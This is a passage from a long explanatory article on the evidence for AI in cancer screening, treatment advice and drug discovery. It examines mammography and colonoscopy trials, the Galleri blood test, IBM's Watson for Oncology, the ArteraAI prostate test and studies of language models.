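Women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had designed the trial to test only whether the new method could be worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. This is called a non-inferiority test. The upper end of the range was 18%, so the trial narrowly passed.

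Passing such a test means that AI is unlikely to increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It does not show that AI reduces them or that the two methods are equally good. The test is still sensible, because a health service might adopt a method that saves nearly half the reading work even if patients did no better. But ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further than the data when it reports that AI-supported screening reduces diagnoses in the following years by 12%. The same caution applies to the counts of aggressive interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive ones (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these figures only descriptively.

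The higher sensitivity was statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation, because finding an overdiagnosed tumour raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%.

Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Per 1,000 women, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers at screening, while only 0.2 fewer came to light afterwards. Random assignment should have made the underlying amount of cancer about the same in both groups. Apart from chance, the remaining 1.2 per 1,000 must be tumours that would have surfaced after the follow-up ended, for instance at the next screening round, or never. If AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, later rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

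In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel infers a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most of the additional tumours were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is only partly convincing, because overdiagnosed tumours would probably also be small and would not have reached the lymph nodes. The better argument is that sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for in situ cancer, whereas early CAD systems increased detection of DCIS, an in situ cancer.

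### Germany, Korea and newer versions of the software

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a German study in which radiologists could choose whether to use AI. It covered 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023. The program labelled examinations it rated as clearly normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the program rated it as highly suspicious, a warning showed the radiologist where to look again. Two radiologists still read every mammogram.

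Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 18%, and did not recall more women. The positive predictive value of a recall rose from 14.9% to 17.9%. But PRAIM did not assign women to the two groups at random. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer and could see the program's label before choosing, so cancer may have been more common in one group than the other. The analysis adjusted for this as far as possible. It did not yet include figures for interval cancers, so PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI on whether the extra detections matter.

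Two other prospective studies tested AI in different roles. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04), and AI alone found nearly as many (0.98). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that adding AI to two radiologists did better than two radiologists alone. In AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 without a significant change in recalls. The Korean result matters most for countries with single reading, the setting in which early CAD had failed.

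*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and gets a detection ratio of 1.13 (range 0.83 to 1.55), but advises against using that number because the studies addressed different questions. That seems right, since a program that replaces a radiologist succeeds if detection stays the same, whereas one that assists a radiologist has to raise detection to be worth paying for.

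Trial results also go out of date quickly as the software is updated. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, up from 87.1%, but showed no gain for interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%).

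The paper also notes that several competing programs reach nearly the same AUC, around 0.92 to 0.93 on Norwegian data, and suggests that this kind of software may be close to the limit of its accuracy. But both versions gave the top score to almost half of the mammograms that came before an interval cancer. Radiologists could still find some of these cancers earlier if they can work out which top scores to trust.

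### Colonoscopy and the risk of losing skill

A colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it. The doctor looks for adenomas, benign growths that sometimes turn into cancer, and removes them through the same instrument. Doctors miss some because adenomas can be flat or sit behind a fold. As the doctor moves the camera, detection software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

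*Augmentation or erosion* ranks colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas where AI has the strongest evidence of benefit, because both have randomised trials. The usual measure in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A 2023 meta-analysis in the Annals of Internal Medicine pooled 21 randomised trials with about 18,000 patients. Doctors found an adenoma in 44% of patients when they used AI software and in 36% when they didn't.

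An increase of that size could matter, since patients of doctors with high detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But that link comes from comparing doctors, and a careful doctor may also do other things better. Most of the extra growths the software finds are small, and few small adenomas ever become cancer. Removing them takes time and carries a slight risk, and patients with more adenomas have more follow-up examinations. Doctors in these trials also knew when they were using the software, which may have affected how carefully they looked.

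Guideline panels have weighed this evidence differently. In 2025, a panel convened by the medical journal The BMJ issued a weak recommendation against routine use of the software, because it expected only a small effect on cancer and a larger burden of follow-up. The same year, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against it. The two bodies largely agree that the software finds more adenomas, but they differ over how much a small, uncertain reduction in cancer is worth.

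Using the software may also make doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, a harm that a trial of the software would not normally detect. Researchers at four Polish colonoscopy centres compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it, and reported the results in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in 2025. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers suggest that the doctors, who were experienced, had come to rely on the software to direct their attention.

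If so, detection suffers whenever the software is unavailable, and trials become harder to interpret. If regular use of AI lowers a doctor's unaided detection rate from 28% to 22%, a later trial comparing the doctor's work with and without AI will overstate the software's benefit, because the difference will include the six percentage points the doctor lost. In the Polish centres, the rate with AI was 25.3%, higher than the unaided rate at the time but lower than the earlier unaided rate.

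The study does not prove loss of skill. It compared two periods, and the patients may have differed between them. The number of examinations was also nearly three quarters higher in the second period, so the doctors may have been more hurried or more tired. Three months is a short time for doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill. A change in attention seems more plausible than a loss of ability, and it might reverse quickly, but nobody has tested that properly. A convincing study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for some months and then test all of them without it.

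### One blood test for many cancers

Mammograms and colonoscopies each look for one kind of cancer, and most kinds have no recommended screening test. Several companies are trying to detect many kinds with a single blood test. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and these fragments carry chemical tags called methyl groups. The pattern of tags differs between tissues and between healthy and cancerous cells. The Galleri test, from the American company GRAIL, measures these patterns. A machine-learning model then classifies whether the sample contains a signal of cancer and, if so, where in the body it probably comes from.

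The test has been on sale in the United States since 2021 as a laboratory service, which did not require FDA approval. It usually costs $700 or more. In 2021 England's National Health Service (NHS) and GRAIL started a randomised trial, NHS-Galleri, with more than 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 who had no symptoms. Participants gave three blood samples about a year apart. One group received Galleri as well as ordinary NHS screening, and the other received ordinary screening alone.

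GRAIL (2026) published detailed results in May 2026, when the investigators presented them at the annual meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Over three rounds, 1,801 participants tested positive and 937 of them had cancer, a positive predictive value of 52%. That is very good for screening; only about 6% of people whom NHS doctors refer urgently for suspected cancer have it. The high predictive value depends on a specificity of 99.55%, far higher than mammography software reaches on its own. The model also identified the right part of the body in 92.5% of cases.

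Sensitivity was much lower. Galleri detected 30.7% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of a blood test. For 12 cancers that the researchers had chosen in advance, which together cause about two thirds of cancer deaths in England, it detected 54.7%. It detects an even smaller share of early tumours, which limits its use for finding cancer early.

The trial's main goal was to reduce the number of people diagnosed at a late stage with one of the 12 cancers, not only to show that the test finds cancers. Doctors use four stages to describe how far a cancer has spread. A stage I tumour is small and local, a stage III cancer has usually reached nearby tissue or lymph nodes, and a stage IV cancer has spread to distant organs. The trial failed to reduce the combined number of stage III and IV diagnoses. The figures in brackets in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

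| Change with Galleri, 12 chosen cancers | Stages III and IV together | Stage IV alone |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 19% more (2% fewer to 43% more) | 9% fewer (29% fewer to 18% more) |
| Second round | 5% fewer (23% fewer to 17% more) | 22% fewer (43% fewer to 6% more) |
| Third round | 12% fewer (27% fewer to 7% more) | 26% fewer (43% to 5% fewer) |
| All three rounds | 3% more (8% fewer to 14% more) | 14% fewer (26% to 0.2% fewer) |

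GRAIL announced a "substantial reduction" in stage IV diagnoses in its headline and reported in the line below that the trial had missed its main goal. The company gives two explanations. First, some cancers that would have reached stage IV were found at stage III, which improves the patient's outlook but doesn't change the combined count of stage III and IV cancers. Second, screening brings diagnoses forward, so late-stage cancers in the Galleri group had already been counted while similar cancers in the other group were still undiscovered. This would produce a surge of stage III cases in Galleri's first round, which did occur.

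GRAIL gives English five-year survival for bowel cancer as 64% at stage III and 11% at stage IV. Because of lead-time bias, these figures do not show what would happen to a patient whose cancer was found at stage III instead of stage IV.

Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research in London says that the press release misrepresents the overall picture by leading with a secondary result, and calls the company's explanation of the stage III increase speculative. His comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*, a collection of scientists' comments for journalists. Several of the confidence intervals for stage IV include the possibility of no effect, and the one for all three rounds barely excludes it. An earlier announcement, in February, had also stressed the stage IV figures. Houlston responded in the Centre's *expert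 reaction to press release from GRAIL on the topline findings* that secondary findings from a trial that missed its main goal can suggest hypotheses but cannot prove a benefit.

Researchers who examine many outcomes will find some differences by chance, so they name one main outcome in advance. The stage IV analysis was also planned in advance, which makes it more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards, but because the trial missed its main outcome, the statistical significance of that analysis is only nominal.

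Nitzan Rosenfeld of the Barts Cancer Institute, commenting in the same May collection, took a view between the two. Rosenfeld thought the trend across the rounds was perhaps the most exciting part of the results, because late-stage diagnoses might keep falling if screening continued. But this had not been tested, and the selection of results published seemed to highlight the favourable ones.

Part of GRAIL's explanation can be tested. If the other group had cancers that doctors had not found yet, its late-stage count should catch up, and the NHS-Galleri researchers plan to repeat the analysis with another 12 months of data. So far, doctors have diagnosed 3,637 cancers of all types in the Galleri group and 3,400 in the other, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*. These totals fit the company's explanation but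 do not prove it. The 237 extra cancers must include some that would have appeared later, but they may also include some that would never have caused trouble.

A fall in stage IV diagnoses is not enough to show that screening saves lives. A British trial of ovarian cancer screening with about 200,000 women, published in The Lancet in 2021, found that yearly blood tests, followed by ultrasound where needed, reduced stage IV diagnoses by about a quarter. The women screened this way were no less likely to die of ovarian cancer, probably because the cancers caught earlier were often too aggressive for treatment to cure. Galleri covers many cancers, some much more treatable than ovarian cancer, so screening with it could still reduce deaths.

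A panel of outside advisers to the FDA, the American regulator, has considered the same evidence. On 23 September 2026 it voted 10 to 0 that Galleri is safe, 6 to 4 that it is effective, and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to Mogensen's *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle*. The panel also had results from a study of more than 35,000 people, in which 287 tested positive and about 60% of those had cancer.

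The panel refused to endorse the words "early detection", because GRAIL had not shown that the test was effective for that purpose, according to ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026). The surgeon Victor van Berkel, who voted in favour, said, "Perhaps my yes is a hopeful rather than an accurate one". The FDA does not have to follow the panel's advice. GRAIL's chief executive told analysts in August that the company expected approval in the first part of 2027, MedTech Dive reports.

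Approval could lead Medicare and private insurers to pay for the test, and as with CAD, payment and wide use would then come before good evidence of benefit. The harms would be different. Few people get a false alarm from Galleri, but those who do may have scans and biopsies for a tumour that isn't there. Many more have a cancer that the test misses, and some of them may put off seeing a doctor when symptoms start. If approval makes most people want the test, it will also be hard to find a comparison group for a longer trial.

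### From earlier diagnosis to fewer deaths

All three kinds of screening have now been tested in randomised trials, which puts them ahead of most medical AI, but none of those trials has shown that fewer people die. How much this matters depends on what the software is added to. Mammography already prevents deaths from breast cancer. If a program does the second radiologist's work without an increase in interval cancers, it probably preserves that benefit, and MASAI is good evidence for this. The trial does not show whether the program prevents additional deaths.

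Colonoscopy software also builds on a procedure that prevents cancer, though the value of finding additional small adenomas is doubtful. By contrast, for most of the cancers that a multi-cancer blood test looks for, no earlier trial has shown that screening saves lives, so trials of the blood test itself are needed to show that it does.

Rosenfeld estimates that a screening trial designed to measure deaths would need close to two decades, by which point the test would probably be obsolete. NHS-Galleri is further along, and its researchers intend to look at deaths in a few years, although they did not design the trial around that outcome. Direct evidence on deaths is unlikely to arrive within ten years for any screening method that enters its first trial now, however quickly the software improves.

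## Advising on treatment, from Watson for Oncology to language models

Once doctors have found a cancer, they must choose between surgery, radiotherapy and a growing list of drugs. In the 2010s the computer company IBM tried to sell software to advise them. Its Watson system had beaten two human champions on the American quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and IBM chose to build on that success in health care, beginning with cancer. "Our moon shot will be the impact we have on health care," said Ginni Rometty, then the chief executive, according to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021). David Ferrucci, the scientist behind Watson, had warned colleagues that his team had engineered it for the quiz and that it might well fail a reading test for seven-year-olds.

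### The MD Anderson project

In October 2013, MD Anderson, a large cancer hospital in Houston, announced that it was using IBM's Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer" (MD Anderson, 2013). It was building the Oncology Expert Advisor with IBM, a program intended to read patients' records and the medical literature, propose treatments and match patients to clinical trials. The project started with leukaemia.

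Medical records were a serious obstacle because they are full of abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes. Lynda Chin, who led the project, described the difficulties to the health news site STAT, whose 2017 investigation also appeared in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Chin also named a shortage of patients, which better reading of the records would not have solved. Even 10,000 patients with lung cancer are not many once researchers divide them into subgroups that respond differently to treatment, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more. MD Anderson also moved to a new records system during the project, and Watson could not access the data in it.

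The hospital spent $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017). IBM withdrew its support in September 2016, and the University of Texas auditors wrote that doctors should not use the system to treat patients. They also faulted Chin for signing contracts without authority and paying for services that contractors had not provided, according to Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. Chin called one signature a genuine mistake, denied the payment charge and maintained that the system was a technical success. The auditors mainly criticized contracts and purchasing, so their report does not settle whether the software gave good advice.

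### One hospital's preferences and made-up patients

IBM developed Watson for Oncology, a separate product, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A nurse or doctor entered a patient's details, and the program listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended), with supporting articles. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. In 2018 IBM counted 230 hospitals as users, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

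Watson for Oncology's recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, although an IBM sales representative said the program could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. Machine learning helped the program find relevant articles, but the doctors decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment those facts called for. STAT's reporters watched three oncologists train it on bladder cancer. When a tumour had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, there was little evidence for any of the options, but the program required a colour rating for each, so the doctors used their own judgment.

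Andrew Seidman, one of the trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias", grounded in the hospital's vast experience. That experience is valuable, particularly for cancers that most oncologists seldom see. But the training included no data on whether patients treated this way lived longer than others, so the program could not correct a mistaken preference.

Some of the patients used to train Watson for Oncology were invented. In 2018 STAT obtained slides that Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had presented inside the company a year earlier. According to the slides, IBM engineers had made up cases, and one or two doctors had told the system how to treat them. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it had begun with real patients, but that IBM later judged synthetic cases to be better for training because old records reflect outdated standards of care. That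 is a reasonable concern in a field where guidelines can change within a week. But invented patients have no outcomes, so even a better learning method could not have learned from these cases which treatments work.

The slides also listed "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one, the program suggested a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed such examples came from system testing, not the care of real patients. STAT reported no deaths from the program's use, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. The documents are good evidence that IBM knew of bad advice while praising the product to customers, but they do not show that anyone was harmed.

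IBM answered that it had released 11 updates in the previous year, but it shelved Watson for Oncology at the end of 2020. In January 2022 it agreed to sell its health division's data and products to the investment firm Francisco Partners, as AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* reports.

### Why agreement with experts proves little

When STAT published its first investigation, IBM had run no clinical trial of Watson for Oncology. Norden compared running one to a randomised trial of parachutes, which nobody needs because the benefit is obvious. The comparison does not fit cancer treatment, where specialists often disagree and the better of two options may add only a few months of life.

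Most research on the program instead measured concordance, the share of patients for whom its advice matched the doctors' choice. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists results from several countries, and the blog Science-Based Medicine adds some from South Korea. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, studied 235 patients with stomach cancer at a Chinese hospital.

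| Country | Cancer | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Lung | 96% | *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* |
| India | Colon | 81% | *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* |
| China | Breast | 79% | *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* |
| China | Stomach | 54.5% | Tian and colleagues |
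| Thailand | Nine cancers | About 80% | *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* |
| South Korea | Colon (high risk) | 73% | Science-Based Medicine |
| South Korea | Stomach | 43% | Science-Based Medicine |
| Denmark | Not given | About 33% | Scientific American |

Part of this spread comes from differences in local practice. In the Chinese study, 55 patients received a drug combination that is standard there but that the program did not offer. If it had, agreement would have risen from 54.5% to 77.9%. Agreement also depends on what counts as a match. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled studies from China, India and South Korea. In the seven studies with full data, the doctors' choice was among the green options for 55% of patients, and among the green or orange options for 84%.

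Even a very high rate of agreement with doctors would not show that the program helps anyone. Suppose doctors choose the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients. A program that always chose the best treatment would agree with them on only 80 patients, while a worse program that copied all their choices, including the mistakes, would agree on all 100.

A blinded comparison avoids some of this difficulty. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, paired the program's advice with the treatments that doctors at a Bangkok hospital had given. The two were identical in 166 of 313 pairs. A panel of oncologists judged the rest without knowing which option came from the program. The panel found the program's option unacceptable in 75 pairs (24%) and the doctors' option unacceptable in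 47 (15%). In 28 pairs it found neither acceptable.

The gap was widest in lung cancer. In 19 pairs only the program's option was unacceptable, and in 4 only the doctors' option was. But the panel came from the doctors' own hospital and defined "acceptable" as consistent with that hospital's practice, which favours the doctors. On the other hand, the researchers, several of whom worked for IBM, left out cases for which the program's treatment was unavailable in Thailand, which favours the program.

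Tian and colleagues also compared survival. Patients whose treatment matched the program's advice survived 30.0 months on average, and the others 16.4 months. Part of this gap may reflect cancer stage rather than the quality of the advice, since 21% of the matching patients were at stage I or II, against 8% of the others. After adjusting for stage and a few other features, the researchers still found a hazard ratio of 0.37, meaning that matching patients died at 37% of the rate of the others.

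That leaves two explanations. The treatments the program favoured may work better, or doctors may have departed from standard treatment when a patient was frail or had a tumour that was difficult in some way the data did not record. Doctors entered the patients into the program only afterwards, so its advice cannot have lengthened anyone's life.

A program that agrees with specialists would be most useful in hospitals that have none. At a hospital in Mongolia with no oncologists, doctors followed the program's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to a manager whose company owned most of the hospital. Advice that matches a good specialist's could well be better than a generalist's guess, provided the hospital can obtain the drugs and give them safely. To find out whether the program helped such patients, someone would have had to compare them with similar patients treated without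 it.

### Predicting an outcome and predicting a benefit

Doctors use two kinds of prediction that are easy to confuse. A prognosis estimates what will happen to a patient, such as the chance that a tumour will spread within ten years. A prediction of treatment effect estimates how much a particular treatment would change that chance.

An accurate prognosis does not establish who will benefit from treatment. In a hypothetical example, one man with prostate cancer has a 30% chance that it will spread, with or without hormone therapy. Another has a 12% chance without the therapy and a 4% chance with it. A perfect prognostic model would rank the first man as higher risk, but only the second benefits from the therapy, so giving it to the men with the worst prognosis would be a mistake here.

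A prognosis is also much easier to learn and to check than a treatment effect. Researchers can have the model predict the outcomes of old cases and compare its predictions with what happened. Old cases don't show the effect of a treatment on each patient. If Y₁ is a patient's outcome with the treatment and Y₀ is the same patient's outcome without it, the effect is Y₁ − Y₀. The patient either has the treatment or does not, so nobody ever sees both outcomes. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

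Ordinary hospital records don't reliably show which treatments work, because doctors choose treatments based partly on a patient's health. If they give a harsh drug mainly to fit patients, those patients will do better than the rest even if the drug is useless, and a model trained on the records will predict that the drug helps. More data of the same kind would only make the model more confident in that wrong prediction.

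A randomised trial avoids the problem for groups but not for individuals. Because researchers assign the treatment at random, the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates its average effect. This is also true within any subgroup that researchers define by information from before treatment, such as "men whose biopsy looks like this".

A trial measures differences between groups of patients less precisely than it measures a treatment's overall effect. Suppose the margin of error for the overall effect is 2 percentage points. If the patients are split into two equal groups, the margin for the effect in each group is about 2.8 points (2 × √2), and the margin for the difference between the two effects is 4 points. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take four times as many patients. Many claims that a test can identify who will benefit from a treatment have failed because the studies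 had too few patients.

### A biopsy test for hormone therapy

ArteraAI, a test for prostate cancer, has dealt with this better than most. Many men who have radiotherapy for prostate cancer also receive androgen deprivation therapy, which lowers testosterone, a hormone that helps these tumours grow. The therapy can prevent the cancer from spreading, but it also causes hot flushes, fatigue, loss of sexual function and weaker bones, so doctors would like to give it only to the men it helps.

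In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) built a model that combines clinical data with digital images of the biopsy. They used samples from 5,727 men in five completed Phase III trials. According to *Biomarkers in prostate cancer*, a statement from a German society of radiation oncologists, they developed the model on four of the trials and tested it on the fifth, RTOG 9408. That trial had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy alone or radiotherapy with four months of hormone therapy.

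The researchers fixed the model before testing it on stored biopsies from 1,594 men in the fifth trial. They divided the men into those it predicted would benefit from hormone therapy and the rest. Because the biopsies were taken before treatment, chance had decided who received the therapy in both groups. The researchers could therefore compare treated with untreated men in each group, using existing years of follow-up. *Catalyzing Precision Medicine*, a review of AI in prostate cancer, gives the results for distant metastasis, the spread of the cancer to other parts of the body.

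| Model's prediction | Men | Hazard ratio for metastasis, with hormone therapy against without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will benefit | 543 (34%) | 0.34 | 0.19 to 0.63 |
| Will not benefit | 1,051 (66%) | 0.92 | 0.59 to 1.43 |

Hormone therapy cut the rate of metastasis by about two thirds (hazard ratio 0.34) among the men who the model predicted would benefit. If 12 in 100 such men developed metastases after radiotherapy alone, about 4 in 100 would do so with hormone therapy added. Hormone therapy had no clear effect in the other group.

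The two ratios have to be compared directly, because one result can be statistically significant and the other not even when the true effects are the same. The published intervals imply that a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 100 times, so the model probably separates men who gain more from men who gain less.

The result for the larger group matters most in practice, because these men might skip hormone therapy, but it is also the less certain finding. Their confidence interval includes a reduction in metastasis of up to 41%, so the trial could not rule out a useful benefit, which matters to a man deciding whether to accept the side effects. The trial enrolled its patients in the 1990s and around 2000, and doctors now give higher doses of radiation, which may change how much hormone therapy adds. Several of the researchers work for Artera, the company that sells the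 test.

Other groups of patients may need their own models. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, a 2026 review, covers a similar model for long-term hormone therapy in men with high-risk prostate cancer. It describes such tools as promising but not fully ready for use, partly because stored trial samples may not reflect how ordinary laboratories prepare and scan tissue.

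The FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate on 31 July 2025 through its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The record, copied in RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN240068*, places the software in a category for prostate cancer prognosis. Artera likewise announced an authorisation to "prognosticate long-term outcomes". This authorisation does not establish that the software can predict who benefits from hormone therapy, and doctors who read that the FDA has authorised the product could easily miss the difference.

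Researchers are now studying how doctors use the AI's result. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports interim results from the ASTuTE trial on how AI affects the decision to give hormone therapy. Whether patients do better as a result is a separate question.

### Language models and patients' questions

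Watson struggled with doctors' notes, but large language models handle such text far better, and anyone can ask them about cancer without buying a hospital system. In a discouraging early test, published in JAMA Oncology in 2023, Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, how to treat 26 types and stages of cancer, wording each question in four ways. Almost every answer included a treatment from American guidelines, but a third of those answers also included one that departed from them. That model is long out of date, and the result is weak evidence about current ones.

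Later studies gave the models better information. In 2024 Palepu and colleagues at Google let a research model called AMIE search the web and criticise its own drafts before advising on 50 invented cases of breast cancer. It gave better advice than trainee doctors but worse advice than experienced oncologists.

Ferber and colleagues (Nature Cancer, 2025) built an agent, a language model that can carry out several steps and use other software. They connected GPT-4 to programs that measure tumours on scans and detect mutations from microscope slides, and gave it access to medical guidelines and a database of cancer genes. On 20 realistic but constructed cases, the agent's answers covered 87% of the points experts considered necessary. GPT-4 without these tools covered 30%, partly because it could not analyse the images. The experts judged 91% of the agent's statements correct and about 2% potentially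 harmful.

Twenty cases are too few to reveal rare, dangerous errors, and the researchers had already gathered the relevant information for each one. An oncologist in a clinic often has to notice that a scan is missing, or that the patient cares more about staying out of hospital than about living a few extra weeks. The study again measured agreement with experts, though it checked individual statements, which is more informative than checking whether two treatment plans match.

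Patients' questions can contain false assumptions. Someone might ask how to choose a hospice because a tumour has reached a lymph node, although doctors can often still cure such a cancer. A helpful answer has to correct the assumption first. Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 585 such questions in a test set called Cancer-Myth. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each corrected the assumption less than 30% of the time. The researchers built the set to be difficult, so these results don't measure the error rate for everyday questions. When oncologists rated answers to questions from real patients, GPT-4 Turbo scored 4.13 out of 5.

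People can also fail to get a good answer from a model that is able to give one. Bean and colleagues (Nature Medicine, 2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they preferred while working through scenarios from general medicine, not cancer care. The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the comparison group. They often left out important details or did not pick the right suggestion from the model's answer.

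Stronger models have since replaced all the ones in these studies and would probably make fewer errors on the same questions. They may also be better at asking for missing details, but testing that requires a study with real users, because benchmark scores would not have predicted the British result.

### Trials that measured what happened to patients

Machine learning has improved an outcome for cancer patients in at least one randomised trial, though not by choosing their treatment. At Duke University, Hong and colleagues used a model to find patients who were likely to need emergency care or a hospital stay during radiotherapy. They randomly assigned these high-risk patients to see a clinician once or twice a week. Patients had an emergency visit or hospital admission during 22.3% of treatment courses with weekly clinician visits and 12.3% of those with twice-weekly visits, they reported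 in the Journal of Clinical Oncology in 2020.

This is a real benefit, and the model only had to provide a prognosis, because the trial itself tested whether acting on the prognosis helped. The trial does not show that the model chose patients better than their doctors would have, since the model had selected every patient in the comparison.

The Kenyan trial of a language model in general clinics measured patients' outcomes and ruled out a large benefit over 14 days. No randomised trial appears to have measured whether cancer patients live longer or better when a language model helps choose their treatment. Such a trial would not always have to wait for deaths, because it could count severe side effects and unplanned hospital stays, which occur within months and matter to patients in themselves.

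Finished trials could provide a faster test for some decisions, much as they did for ArteraAI. Researchers could give a language model each participant's records from before treatment and ask which of the trial's two treatments it would choose. They could then compare participants who happened to receive the model's choice with those who received the other treatment. To be useful, the model's choices would have to lead to better results than giving everyone the treatment that did better overall in the trial. The method works only for treatments that a trial has already compared, and researchers would need to check that the model had not been trained on the participants' outcomes.

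## Designing cancer drugs by computer

Better advice can only help people choose among existing treatments, and for many advanced cancers none of them works for long. Researchers also use machine learning to look for new drugs. Before the first trial in people, they choose a target, work out its shape, find a molecule that acts on it and try to discard molecules that would be toxic. Software now speeds up each of these steps, though by very different amounts.

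### Choosing a target

A good cancer target is a protein that the tumour needs and healthy tissue can do without. The evidence comes from many kinds of data, such as which genes are often mutated in tumours and which ones cancer cells in a dish need to survive. A model can combine these data and rank thousands of genes in hours, but the ranking is only a list of guesses. Researchers still have to block a candidate protein in cancer cells and then in animals to see whether tumours shrink, and only a trial shows whether the same happens in patients.

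Models also reflect the habits of the people who produced their training data. *Target discovery and drug design in the era of artificial intelligence*, a review of these methods, warns that training data are skewed towards well-studied targets and contain few reliable negative results, and that models trained on cell lines do not always work on patient samples. Drug companies already concentrate on familiar proteins. According to Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, Daphne Koller, who founded the drug company insitro, counted 37 targets that each had more than 50 drugs aimed at them and together accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairings in development in 2024.

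Koller argues that drug designers have become good at making drugs that act on a chosen target, but that they often choose the wrong target. Shaywitz largely agrees but adds that a drug can also fail because too little of it reaches the tumour or because the trial was badly designed. A failed drug therefore does not prove that the target was wrong.

### Virtual cells and simple baselines

A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or to a change in its genes. With a good one, researchers could choose drug targets much faster. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form roughly 200 million pairs, far too many to test in a laboratory. Researchers could switch off each pair in a simulated tumour cell, then test only the most promising pairs in real cells.

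The training data come from experiments in which researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a gene up or down in a cell, then measure the activity of all the cell's other genes. In 2023 *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that a deep learning model, a neural network with many layers, predicted these effects better than the alternatives. Other researchers then built foundation models, which learn from millions of undisturbed cells before being adapted to the task.

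Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with much simpler methods. They used data from leukaemia cells in which an earlier team had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and then had to predict the other half. The rival method just added up the two single effects:

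predicted activity = activity with gene A turned up + activity with gene B turned up − normal activity

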